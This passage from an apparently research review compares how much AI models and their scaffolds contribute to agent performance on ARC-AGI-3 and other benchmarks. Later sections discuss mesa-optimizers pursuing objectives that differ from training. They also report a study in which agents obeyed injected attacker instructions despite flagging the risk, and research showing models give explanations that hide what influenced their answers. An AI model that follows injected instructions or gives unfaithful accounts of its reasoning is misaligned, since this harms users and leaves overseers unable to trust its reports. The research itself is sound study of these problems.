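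With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set. The same model had scored 13.3% with the foundation's scaffold and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The conditions weren't equal, because in the Schema runs Sol could use coding tools, and Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80% at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. A mixture of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% under the same rerun rule.

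The model may not have needed so much instruction. Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with three scaffolds that prescribe more of the model's work. They limited every game to 500 actions and rescored the released runs with the current scoring formula.

| Models | More prescriptive scaffold | PRO-LONG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | WorldModeler: 45.1% | 41.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | Arcgentica: 39.0% | 42.4% |
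| Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 for Schema), better of two runs | Schema: 84.4% | 82.1% |

WorldModeler has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to write and update a simulator of the game. Arcgentica divides the work among an explorer, a theorist, a tester and a solver. These instructions changed the score by 2 to 4 points in either direction, and most of the differences are within the variation between runs. PRO-LONG used about a quarter as many tokens as Schema and a sixth as many as WorldModeler. A long-term record, code and a capable model seem to account for most of the performance of all four scaffolds, because the model already tends to write simulators when it can.

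ARC Prize made a similar observation when it ran GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG. In tu93, Astra wrote tools that no person had designed. It wrote a maze solver, then added one program for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

The foundation's competition gives some evidence about smaller models, which have to run offline. According to ARC Prize, the second-place entry at the end of June was Reki, whose creator wrote rules that make exploratory clicks favor small, button-like shapes in rare colors. If clicking on one type of object never changes anything, the program stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. Like the rules that directed Go-Explore, these rely on human judgment, and favoring small shapes would mislead the program in a game whose important objects are large.

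The winning team, Tufa Labs, kept its scaffold general and let Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, write and run its own Python code. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse. It went on to win the full competition with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. The third entry could generate several possible actions and score them, but its best run had this feature switched off. Each entry used a different combination of model and program, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of hand-written rules, but it suggests that even fairly small models can do without them.

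### Continual Harness: a scaffold that the model edits

A scaffold can also contain strategies that the model wrote while playing. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, describes a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro starts each game without information about it and edits four parts of its own scaffold:

- The system prompt holds the current strategy, including hypotheses and planned experiments.
- Memory holds facts and possible rules. Each has a confidence rating from 1 for a guess to 5 for a rule that the agent has confirmed repeatedly.
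- Skills are Python programs that analyze the grid or carry out a series of moves, like the programs in Voyager's library.
- Subagents are further calls to a model that handle smaller tasks in separate conversations.

At regular intervals, and after each completed level or lost game, the scaffold calls a model that Karten names the Refiner. The Refiner rereads the record of recent moves, looks for evidence of stable rules and can rewrite any of the four parts. The game then continues from the same point, so the agent can use a corrected rule on its next move.

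Karten compared this system with Hermes, another scaffold that can save memories and skills. Both used the same Gemini model and played each game in the public set once.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Hermes completed more levels but scored less than half as much because the scoring formula heavily penalizes extra actions. A level completed in 1.48 times the baseline number of actions earns about 46%, while one completed in 15.3 times the baseline earns 0.4%.

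The two agents also had different stopping rules, which makes some of these rows misleading. Continual Harness had to stop a game when it used more than five times the human baseline on a level, more than 5,000 actions in total or more than $100. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions. It could therefore complete many levels with more than five times the baseline, which Continual Harness could never do, and this raises Hermes's average and its cost. The rules don't explain the difference in score, though, because extra actions can only add completed levels to Hermes's total. A stricter limit would have left its score the same or lowered it.

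Across the 25 games, 62% of the actions that Continual Harness took came from saved skills. Hermes used only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) to save skills or memories. It often wrote useful programs, such as search algorithms and grid readers, then discarded them and wrote them again. Both agents had the same weights and could save code, so the habit of saving it must have come from the scaffold's instructions and structure.

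After inspecting successful runs, Karten credits most of the gain to reusable skills and the Refiner. No ablation removed either one, so their separate effects are unknown. The agents also differed in other ways, and with only one run per game, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

It is hard to say whose judgment such a scaffold contains. People decided that it would have four parts, when the Refiner would run and how to rate confidence, and these choices would be the same for any game. Gemini wrote the contents, such as the rule that a certain shape rotates when clicked, based on evidence from the game. If the agent runs a saved skill for 20 moves, ordinary code picks each move, but the model wrote that code and chose to run it. Crediting all 62% of those actions to the scaffold would hide the model's part in choosing them.

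The model's mistakes also become part of the scaffold. Karten warns that misleading evidence can distort the stored rules, and that the Refiner needs better ways to check which parts of a record should become a memory or a skill. The confidence ratings help separate guesses from established facts, but the model assigns them itself. Continual Harness also works best with strong models, presumably because a weaker one would write worse rules and then keep following them.

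### The dispute over minimal scaffolds

The ARC Prize Foundation had argued at launch that its official leaderboard should use no special scaffold. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into designing a system for these games. People can raise a system's score by writing enough instructions into its scaffold, without making the system better at anything else. A minimal scaffold also puts every company's model under the same conditions. The foundation compared this to a person arriving at the testing center without training, strategy advice or external tools, and expected a generally intelligent system to manage under similar conditions.

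OpenAI replied that no test measures a model by itself. Deleting private reasoning is also a design decision, and it affects the result as much as adding a feature does. OpenAI also uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a score obtained without them is a poor guide to how the model performs in actual use. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the size of the improvement supports its point.

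The foundation's comparison with a human visitor supports OpenAI's position on memory. People in the testing center had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Retaining the model's reasoning brings its conditions closer to theirs. A searchable log with Python goes beyond what people had, so ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

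The foundation has a stronger case on comparisons between companies. Each developer's memory features work differently, so a difference between two adapter scores could come from the features or the weights. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's interface preserves, but they can read all the notes in the standard scaffold. Astra's notes were unusually compact. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Researchers would not have seen much of this if the model could have relied on its hidden reasoning.

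ARC Prize now reports results for both scaffolds and treats them as tests of different things, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard scaffold tests how well a model performs with notes it has chosen to keep, while the adapter tests its performance with the memory its developer built for it.

### Scaffold ideas behind the model's interface

The foundation predicted in its launch paper that the best general ideas from scaffolds would end up behind model companies' APIs. It gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first got from existing models by adding examples to their prompts. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and released it as part of o1, which reasons before answering without being prompted to.

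Memory on ARC-AGI-3 partly fits this prediction. In March, an agent needed an outside team's program to make good use of a long history. By September, a developer could turn on OpenAI's memory features and Astra would play almost perfectly. But OpenAI's products already used these features in July, so they didn't originate in scaffolds for this benchmark.

Moving a function behind the interface is also different from moving it into the weights. Compaction runs on OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, but it is still a procedure outside the model. A customer who sends a message and receives an answer can't tell whether the weights or a procedure around them performed the function.

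Some abilities that scaffolds once supplied now seem to be in the models' weights. Harness-Zero trained a model to keep behaving as it had with a scaffold after the scaffold was removed, and something similar may have happened in commercial models on a larger scale. With the standard scaffold, the best semi-private score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. The foundation changed some details of its testing over the year, but later models were clearly much better at keeping useful notes and working out rules. GPT-5.5 and Astra also wrote simulators of the games without the instructions that WorldModeler and Schema contain.

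A researcher can still turn off the provider adapter and measure how much performance drops, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Retained reasoning and compaction are separate settings in OpenAI's interface, so outsiders can also test one without the other. But they can't read the preserved reasoning, so they can't trace how the model used it, whereas Fox and colleagues could see every search of their log.

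## Measuring the shares of model and scaffold

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 without the provider adapter. Those 36 points aren't the adapter's share of the score, because removing the model would reduce the score to zero. Researchers divide scores between model and scaffold with one calculation from game theory and another from statistics. The two can give different results for the same data, and both depend on what the researchers chose to compare.

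### Removing one part at a time counts some points twice

In the Intelligent Go-Explore experiments, for example, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the archive, GPT-4 without it (as ReAct), and the archive with random choices on the Cooking Game. Random choices failed every time even with the archive, so the table includes an assumed failure for random choices without it.

| Success rate | No archive | Archive |
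|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0% (assumed) | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 92% |

Removing the model from the full system costs 92 points, and removing the archive costs 36. Together that makes 128 points, although the system only has 92 to lose. The archive adds 36 points when GPT-4 makes the choices and nothing when they are random, so those 36 points require both parts. Either removal destroys them, and an ablation table therefore counts them twice. Adding each part alone has the opposite problem, since the model earns 56 points and the archive none, which leaves 36 unexplained. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction:

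92 − 56 − 0 + 0 = 36

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value averages what each part adds over every order in which one could add the parts. With two parts there are two orders:

| Order | Model adds | Archive adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then archive | 56 | 36 |
| Archive first, then model | 92 | 0 |
| Average | 74 | 18 |

The model's share is 74 points and the archive's is 18, which add up to the total of 92. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), a paper about errors in loan-loss forecasts, lists among the properties that characterize the Shapley value that the shares add up to the total, that interchangeable parts get equal shares, and that a part that never changes the result gets nothing.

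The calculation credits each part with what it achieves alone plus half of the interaction. The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the Cooking Game shows that exactly half should go to the archive. The split also hides how much the parts depend on each other. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) used Shapley values to find out which roles in a search agent had gained from reinforcement learning. One role contributed its share only when the trained model also controlled the agent's decisions, so its share alone was misleading. It is therefore better to report the interaction of 36 alongside the two shares.

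Shapley values can be more useful than removing parts one at a time. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranked the steps of written skills by several methods, then deleted the top-ranked steps and measured how much the agent's performance fell. It fell fastest with the Shapley ranking.

The figures of 74 and 18 are rough. Besides the archive, ReAct lacks the full system's exact resets, list of actions already tried and instructions to explore systematically, so the 18 points are the share of all four together. With 25 runs per version, the 36-point gain attributed to the archive has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the share could be anywhere from 7 to 29.

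The shares also depend on the baseline. If GPT-4 without written reasoning (40%) replaces ReAct, the model's share becomes 66 points and the archive's 26. How the agent is divided into parts matters too. With the archive in place but states chosen at random, the agent succeeded 76% of the time. If we keep ReAct as the baseline and treat the choice of states as a third part, that choice gets 5 points and the rest of the model's work gets 71, while the archive's share drops from 18 to 15 even though the agent is the same.

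### The same component can help one model and hurt another

A Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of parts, and each extra part doubles the number of combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. The main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was present in every combination, so the shares divide credit among the scaffold's components, not between the scaffold and the model.

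On questions that required combining several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tools had a share of 0.177 and planning had a share of −0.029, which means that adding planning lowered the score on average. Over ten repetitions, the agent with tools alone scored 0.233, and the agent with all five components scored 0.177.

Adding reflection on top of tools lowered the small model's score by 0.040 over those repetitions. It raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by 0.072, but Liu ran that test only once. If the reversal is real, a component's share depends on the model it is used with.

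### Dividing the variation between scores

Most of the 2026 studies divide the variation among many agents instead of the score of one. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran every model they tested in every harness several times and wrote each score as a sum:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here y is the average score over a set of tasks in one run, and μ is the average over all runs. The model effect α is how far the model's average is above or below μ, and the harness effect β is the same for the harness. The interaction γ is how much better or worse the model and harness do as a pair than those two effects alone would give. The last term, ε, is the difference between this run's score and the pair's average.

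Squaring each term and adding up the squares over all runs gives four sums:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(runs)

Dividing each sum by the total gives its share of the variance. The four sums add up exactly to the total because every model ran with every harness equally often.

The Cooking Game shows how this differs from the Shapley calculation. Suppose random choice counts as a second model and having no archive as a second scaffold. The overall average is 37. The versions with GPT-4 average 74, or 37 more, and the versions with an archive average 46, or 9 more. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 37 + 37 + 9 = 83 for the full system, but it scores 92, so the interaction is 9. The squares of the model, archive and interaction effects are 1,369, 81 and 81, and they are the same for the other three versions. The model therefore accounts for 89% of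 the variance, the archive for 5% and the interaction for 5%.

The Shapley shares of the same results were 80% and 20%. Squaring makes a large effect look even larger next to a small one.

A Shapley share compares an agent with versions that lack a part, whereas a variance share measures how much the tested options differ from one another. If every scaffold in a study has a good archive, archives explain none of the variance, even if every agent would fail without one.

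### Medical tasks: about a quarter for the harness

Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. Each combination of model and harness attempted 107 medical tasks three times. The table shows the shares of variance for the four kinds of task.

| | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
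| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Processing clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Using hospital websites | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The harness mattered most when the patient history was too long for the model to read at once. This fits the evidence from games that memory often limits agents. In data processing, agents succeeded so rarely that results varied about as much between repeated runs of the same model and harness as between different models.

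A large harness share doesn't necessarily mean that some harnesses direct the model better. In the first two kinds of task, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how good the answers were. With Qwen 3.6, for instance, one harness hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

The team also built a harness with parts they could switch off. Removing its planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the website tasks from 0.18 to about zero but made no difference to Qwen's. Without the tool, GPT-OSS-120B stopped after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5. The interaction term captures differences like this one, which depend on the combination of model and harness.

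### Why studies of coding and science give other figures

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance, the scaffold 0.3% and their interaction 0.4%. Differences between tasks explained 32%, and the remaining 65% was unexplained.

The model's share is much smaller than the 57.5% in the medical study, mostly because the two teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before calculating the shares, while Dan and colleagues used individual successes and failures. Individual results vary so much that even a large gap between models would account for only a small share of the variance. About 94% of Dan and colleagues' attempts succeeded, so a single result had a variance of 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.056. The three models averaged 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%,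 and the variance of those averages is only 0.0015, or 2.6% of 0.056.

The two studies give similar results once variation due to tasks and chance is excluded. The model accounts for 80% of the remaining variation in the programming study and 70% in the medical one. The scaffold accounts for 9% and 15%, and the interaction between the two for 11% and 15%.

A scaffold can also have effects that success rates don't measure. Kimi K3, one of the three models, used 1.3 million tokens per solved programming task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, at almost the same success rate.

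*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found a much larger role for scaffolds. It estimated separate effects for 7 models and 10 scaffolds from results that developers had submitted to SWE-bench, an earlier set of programming tasks. The best and worst models were 47.9 points apart, and the best and worst scaffolds were 37.6 points apart. These figures are ranges rather than shares of variance, so they depend only on the extremes and tend to grow as more models or scaffolds are compared. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, and their scaffolds varied far more in quality than three mature ones from 2026.

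The evidence is also weaker because developers picked and tuned their own combinations of model and scaffold, so a good scaffold score may partly reflect a skilled team. The calculation has 16 adjustable numbers and uses only 20 of the 70 possible pairs, so its almost perfect fit is little evidence that model and scaffold effects simply add up. In fact, the order of two scaffolds reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, so you can't find out which model is better by subtracting a fixed scaffold bonus from each score.

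At the other extreme, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributed 1.5% of explained variance to the scaffold. The researchers varied models and scaffolds independently in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. Some tasks resemble exploration, such as working out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements or choosing tests to identify unknown ions in a solution.

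In one study, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the type and scope of the task for 30.1%. Explained variance covers only the variation that the study's statistical model could predict, and the estimates of reasoning ability came from a separate set of questions. These percentages therefore aren't comparable with those from the medical or programming studies.

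The scaffold share was small because the study compared only two scaffolds, ReAct and a standard interface for calling tools, which differ mainly in how the model writes its actions. Neither had an archive or a skill library. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering can't repair the models' poor scientific reasoning, but a comparison of two such similar scaffolds is too narrow to support that conclusion. They have some other evidence for it, since giving agents the first steps of a successful attempt didn't help with tasks that required forming hypotheses. Agents improved on those tasks only when they were given nearly complete solutions.

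### The choice of scaffolds can reverse the result

Lu and colleagues' results in the Game of 24 show how much depends on the options in the comparison. They tested three models, each in four ways: alone, with ReAct, with Reflexion and with Intelligent Go-Explore. Applying the variance formula to all twelve success rates, and then to ReAct and Reflexion alone, gives these shares:

| Scaffolds compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
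|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19% | 64% | 16% |
| Only ReAct and Reflexion | 58% | 2% | 40% |

Both rows use the same models, puzzles and success rates. The scaffold appears to matter more than the model when all four scaffolds are compared, but hardly at all when only ReAct and Reflexion are compared.

The measured shares also depend on which models are compared. Wang and colleagues divided the variance from changing the harness by the variance from changing the model. For finding facts in patient histories, the ratio was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with three of them. They also cite a ratio of 7.8 from another team, which compared three frontier models in three configurations of one harness on programming tasks. When strong models perform similarly, changing the model produces little variance, so the ratio is higher.

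A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The percentage can help a developer choose among those options, but it doesn't measure how much the model's weights contribute to an agent's work.

### The experiment that exploration research still needs

Most studies that test each of several models with each of several scaffolds use programming, medical tasks or question answering, where the agent usually knows what it is looking for. Experiments on exploration more often change one thing at a time. For example, Lu and colleagues ablated four parts of Intelligent Go-Explore but tested only six of the 16 possible combinations. Running each of the other ten 25 times in the Cooking Game would have cost about $320, at their average of $1.28 per run in text adventures.

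A better experiment would test several ways of choosing with each of several scaffolds. The choices could come from random selection, a carefully written rule, a small model or a large one. The rule would fill a gap in Lu and colleagues' ablations, which mostly replaced the model's choices with random ones. Each scaffold could include or omit any of three parts: returning to saved states, a list of tried actions and a searchable record of earlier attempts. That gives eight scaffolds, and combining them with the four ways of choosing gives 32 versions of the agent.

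All versions would need to play the same unfamiliar games with the same number of moves. The researchers should also record how much of each game the agent discovered, because an agent can explore well and still fail at the last step. Comparing success rates near 50% to within 10 points takes about 200 attempts per version, for instance 20 games played ten times each. Testing 32 versions would therefore take 6,400 attempts, and a language model would have to make the choices in half of them.

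Testing more games can't make up for testing too few scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and derived a limit on how reliably a benchmark can rank models, even with infinitely many tasks:

reliability = M / (M + I/n)

M is the variance between models, I is the variance from the interaction of model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, reliability can reach at most 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight. In the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues studied, adding unlimited tasks but no scaffolds would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. They also found that scaffolds often change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. An exploration study should publish the result for each game, since two scaffolds with the same average may help the model find very different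 things.

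## What the evidence implies for where optimization happens

Dividing a score between model and scaffold shows how much the result depends on each, but not which one is optimizing, in the sense of searching for ways to reach a goal. This matters for safety because a model that has learned to search for ways to reach some objective may pursue it in any scaffold, whereas if the search is in a program that people wrote, they can read the objective and change it.

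Intelligent Go-Explore is a useful test case because its parts are easy to tell apart. A program runs the loop and stores the candidate states, the prompt contains the goal, and the model's weights determine which state looks most promising. Whether any of these parts counts as an optimizer depends on the definition.

### Search under an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Useful behavior isn't enough to qualify. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer compared ways of doing so.

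Training a neural network is also a search, through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. The network it produces may only apply learned rules of thumb, or it may run its own search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective might differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behavior won't show which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects.

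Intelligent Go-Explore as a whole fits the definition of an optimizer fairly well. It searches through states and actions, and its prompt describes the goal, although no code calculates a score. But the loop isn't a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues call similar designs "hard-coded optimization", where people program the search and the network supplies only the objective. Their example is game programs that combine a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. GPT-4 has a similar role in Intelligent Go-Explore, except that it also picks the moves.

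The visible search therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 is a mesa-optimizer. When prompted for the most promising state, GPT-4 may recognize that holding a key is usually good, or it may search by working out what could follow from each state and comparing the results. Both processes can produce the same answer, and whether GPT-4 meets the definition depends on which one runs inside the network.

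### When training might produce a searching network

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training would favor an internal search. It gives the total optimization available in each situation as

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the amount of optimization that training can provide, N is the number of situations that each need a different policy, x is the amount of searching the network does in each situation, and f(x) is the amount of optimization needed to train a network that can search that much. Suppose P is 1,000, and training a network with x = 5 takes 400. With 10 situations, a network that doesn't search gets 1,000/10 = 100 units of optimization per situation, and the one that searches gets 600/10 + 5 = 65. With 1,000 situations, searching is better, because the network that searches gets 5.6 units per situation and the other gets 1.

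They admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. But if it is roughly right, language models are plausible candidates for mesa-optimization because their training text is so varied. Hard-coded search should reduce the benefit of internal search, but only for a network trained with it. Nobody trained GPT-4 inside Intelligent Go-Explore's loop, so the loop can't have made GPT-4 less likely to search internally.

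Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to make mesa-optimization more likely, since a network that can save intermediate results has more time to compute. In 2019, they called a network that stored information across episodes "completely hypothetical". Agents that keep a log over several games of NetHack now come close to this, although the scaffold stores the log.

### Traces of plans inside a model

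In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes with the whole map in view. They trained small decoders to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

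Before the model had written any reasoning, its activations contained some information about moves several steps ahead. From these activations, the best decoder predicted the next move 41.5% of the time (25% by chance) and all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time (0.1% by chance). After the reasoning, its accuracy rose to 66.5% for the next move but fell for long sequences.

That evidence is weaker than it may sound, because a habit of heading towards the goal would also make several moves predictable, even if the model never compared alternative plans. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the decoded plans cause the moves.

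A model can also search in its written reasoning, for example by listing where three doors might lead and rejecting two of them. Lu and colleagues cite a language model that was trained to imitate graph search in text, so this is possible. In the harder environments, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each choice and may have been running small searches inside the program's larger one, but we can't tell from success rates alone.

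Optimization can also happen in code that a coding agent writes. The maze solver that GPT-6 Astra wrote for an ARC-AGI-3 game is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it is outside both the model's weights and the scaffold that people designed.

### Recovering from disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition doesn't require the system to contain an internal search. One such system is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still ends up at 1.414.

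Intelligent Go-Explore behaves similarly when it searches a maze for a coin. If someone moved the agent to the wrong room, the program would soon restore an archived state and continue the search. Replacing "coin" with "lamp" in the goal should redirect the whole system. Flint calls this retargetability, meaning that a tiny change gives the system a new target and leaves it just as effective.

Flint doubts that every optimizing system has an identifiable part that does the optimizing. A person trying to earn money needs a working liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is the part that pursues money. An ablation can likewise show that a part is necessary without showing that it is the optimizer. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's actions with random ones, the agent never completed the Cooking Game, which shows only that the system needed GPT-4's choices.

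### Adapting when actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice between two squares. It ends up on the square it aims for 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learned this, it would go left for the same 70% chance. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe became wider, so it isn't an agent.

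By this test, the reinforcement learning process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. The trained policy usually isn't, because it stays the same after training. Language models blur this distinction because their choices can change when the prompt contains new evidence, even though their weights are also frozen.

Language models still need a scaffold that supplies the evidence. When Yu and Lu altered Minecraft's recipes, ADAM worked out the new requirements by experiment, while Voyager struggled even though it used the same language model. ADAM comes much closer than Voyager to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent because of its scaffold.

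The definition doesn't settle where one agent ends and another begins. Kenton and colleagues analyze a system in which one network picks actions and another estimates how good they are. The system contains two agents when modeled in detail but only one when modeled more coarsely. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) similarly object that two descriptions of essentially the same system can be classified differently depending on which variables the researcher includes. They instead propose a graded measure based on how well an assumed goal predicts the system's behavior.

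### Measuring how goal-directed a model is

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R* is the result we would expect if the agent fully used the abilities it showed on separate subtasks. In one task, the agent measures blocks with an unreliable ruler, then builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random towers average 15 cm and the agent's towers average 16 cm, but we would expect 17 cm if it fully used its measuring skills. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

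Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Early models in bandit games also stopped gathering information too soon. But a scaffold that required five measurements per block could raise the score without changing the weights, so the score depends on the setup as well as the model.

Arghal and colleagues found signs that a model's weights can lead it away from the goal in its prompt. In some of their mazes, they placed a key but no door, which made the key useless. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. Other mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes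 without the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The same association would help an agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that measures based on behavior fail when goals are coarse or underspecified. "Select the most promising state" is such a goal because nobody has defined the correct answer.

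### The case for the weights

In Intelligent Go-Explore, the ranking of a room with a locked chest above an empty corridor comes from the language model's weights, not from the program. The agent did much worse in BabyAI when random selection replaced the model's choices. The model therefore directs exploration in the sense of identifying where to look.

The main difficulty for this view is that a model with the same weights can explore very well or badly depending on its scaffold, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A defender can reply that the better scaffold supplied memory but no advice about where to explore. On this account, a model without memory would choose worse actions, but it would still be the one choosing them.

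Researchers could test how much the choice of state depends on the model by saving a few hundred archives from past runs and having several models pick a state from each. They could also apply a simple rule, such as choosing the state where the agent holds the most objects. If the models and the rule nearly always agreed, the archive's contents would largely determine the choice. Lu and colleagues tried three models in the Game of 24, but the success rates they report don't show whether the models favored the same states.

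### The case for the scaffold

The scaffold stores the options, restores old states and sets how many moves to make from each one. Go-Explore did all this on Atari games without a language model. In Coin Collector, GPT-4 succeeded only when it had an archive.

A loop with nothing to guide it explores aimlessly, as the random versions did in the Cooking Game. Anyone who claims that the scaffold directs exploration has to explain where its knowledge of the game comes from. One answer is that a person or a model can write that knowledge into the scaffold. AutoGPT completed some Minecraft tasks only after it received Voyager's skill library, which GPT-4 had written. In Continual Harness, Gemini wrote rules into its own scaffold. Another model could now follow what GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

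Researchers could test the scaffold's role by replacing the agent's archive or notes halfway through a game with those from a different run. If the agent carried on as before, those records weren't directing it. Fox and colleagues did something similar when they deleted GPT-5.5's own files after every call. The score hardly changed when a complete log was still available, so the model's notes can't have been directing much. Removing the log changed the score far more.

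### The case for the combined system

In the Cooking Game, the archive helped only when GPT-4 made the choices, so the gain depended on both. This is unsurprising in Flint's view, where the sensible question is whether the whole system reliably reaches its target.

If optimization happens in the model and scaffold together, the average effect of each won't be enough to predict how a particular pair behaves. Several studies measured interactions that support this, though they were usually smaller than the effect of the model. This view might not help an engineer decide what to fix, since every machine works as a whole. Some functions also have an obvious location, such as the goal, which is a sentence in a text file.

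Changing only the goal text would be a good test of where an agent's goal is located. If the agent dropped its old goal and pursued the new one equally well, the goal would be in the text, and people could study it separately from the rest of the agent. If it kept collecting useless keys, as GPT-OSS-20B did, part of the goal would be in the weights.

Intelligent Go-Explore is probably best described as a hand-written search that relies on a learned evaluator. That description fits less well when a model reasons at length before each move or writes its own search programs, because the model then does more of the searching.

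### What people can read and block

People can also inspect and edit some parts of an agent more easily than others. They can open an archive, see which states it contains and delete one, after which the agent can no longer return there directly. They can cross a task off a list or correct a line in a stored skill. But when GPT-4 answers that state 14 is the most promising, they can't find the reason in a line of code.

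Lu and colleagues suggest making their method safer by using careful prompts or training on written principles to steer the agent away from unsafe behavior, and by having the model explain each of its choices. They write that this could lead to "safe and interpretable exploration", but they didn't test either idea.

Steering is harder outside a simulator. In the experiments, the program could restore an earlier state if the agent broke something. The archive filter runs only after an action has produced a new state, so on a real computer or robot it might reject the state after the damage was done. A check meant to prevent damage would have to run before the action.

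A model can also recognize a danger and still fail to avoid it. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in which some of the material contained an attacker's instructions. GLM-5.2, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, identified the risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs. Some of the warnings may have come too late to help.

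### Do explanations give the real reasons?

Asking a model to explain a choice is useful only if the explanation reflects what caused the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments that tested this. In one, researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. When this pattern led models to wrong answers, they still wrote detailed arguments for those answers. In another, researchers put an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted and justified it, but almost never mentioned its influence.

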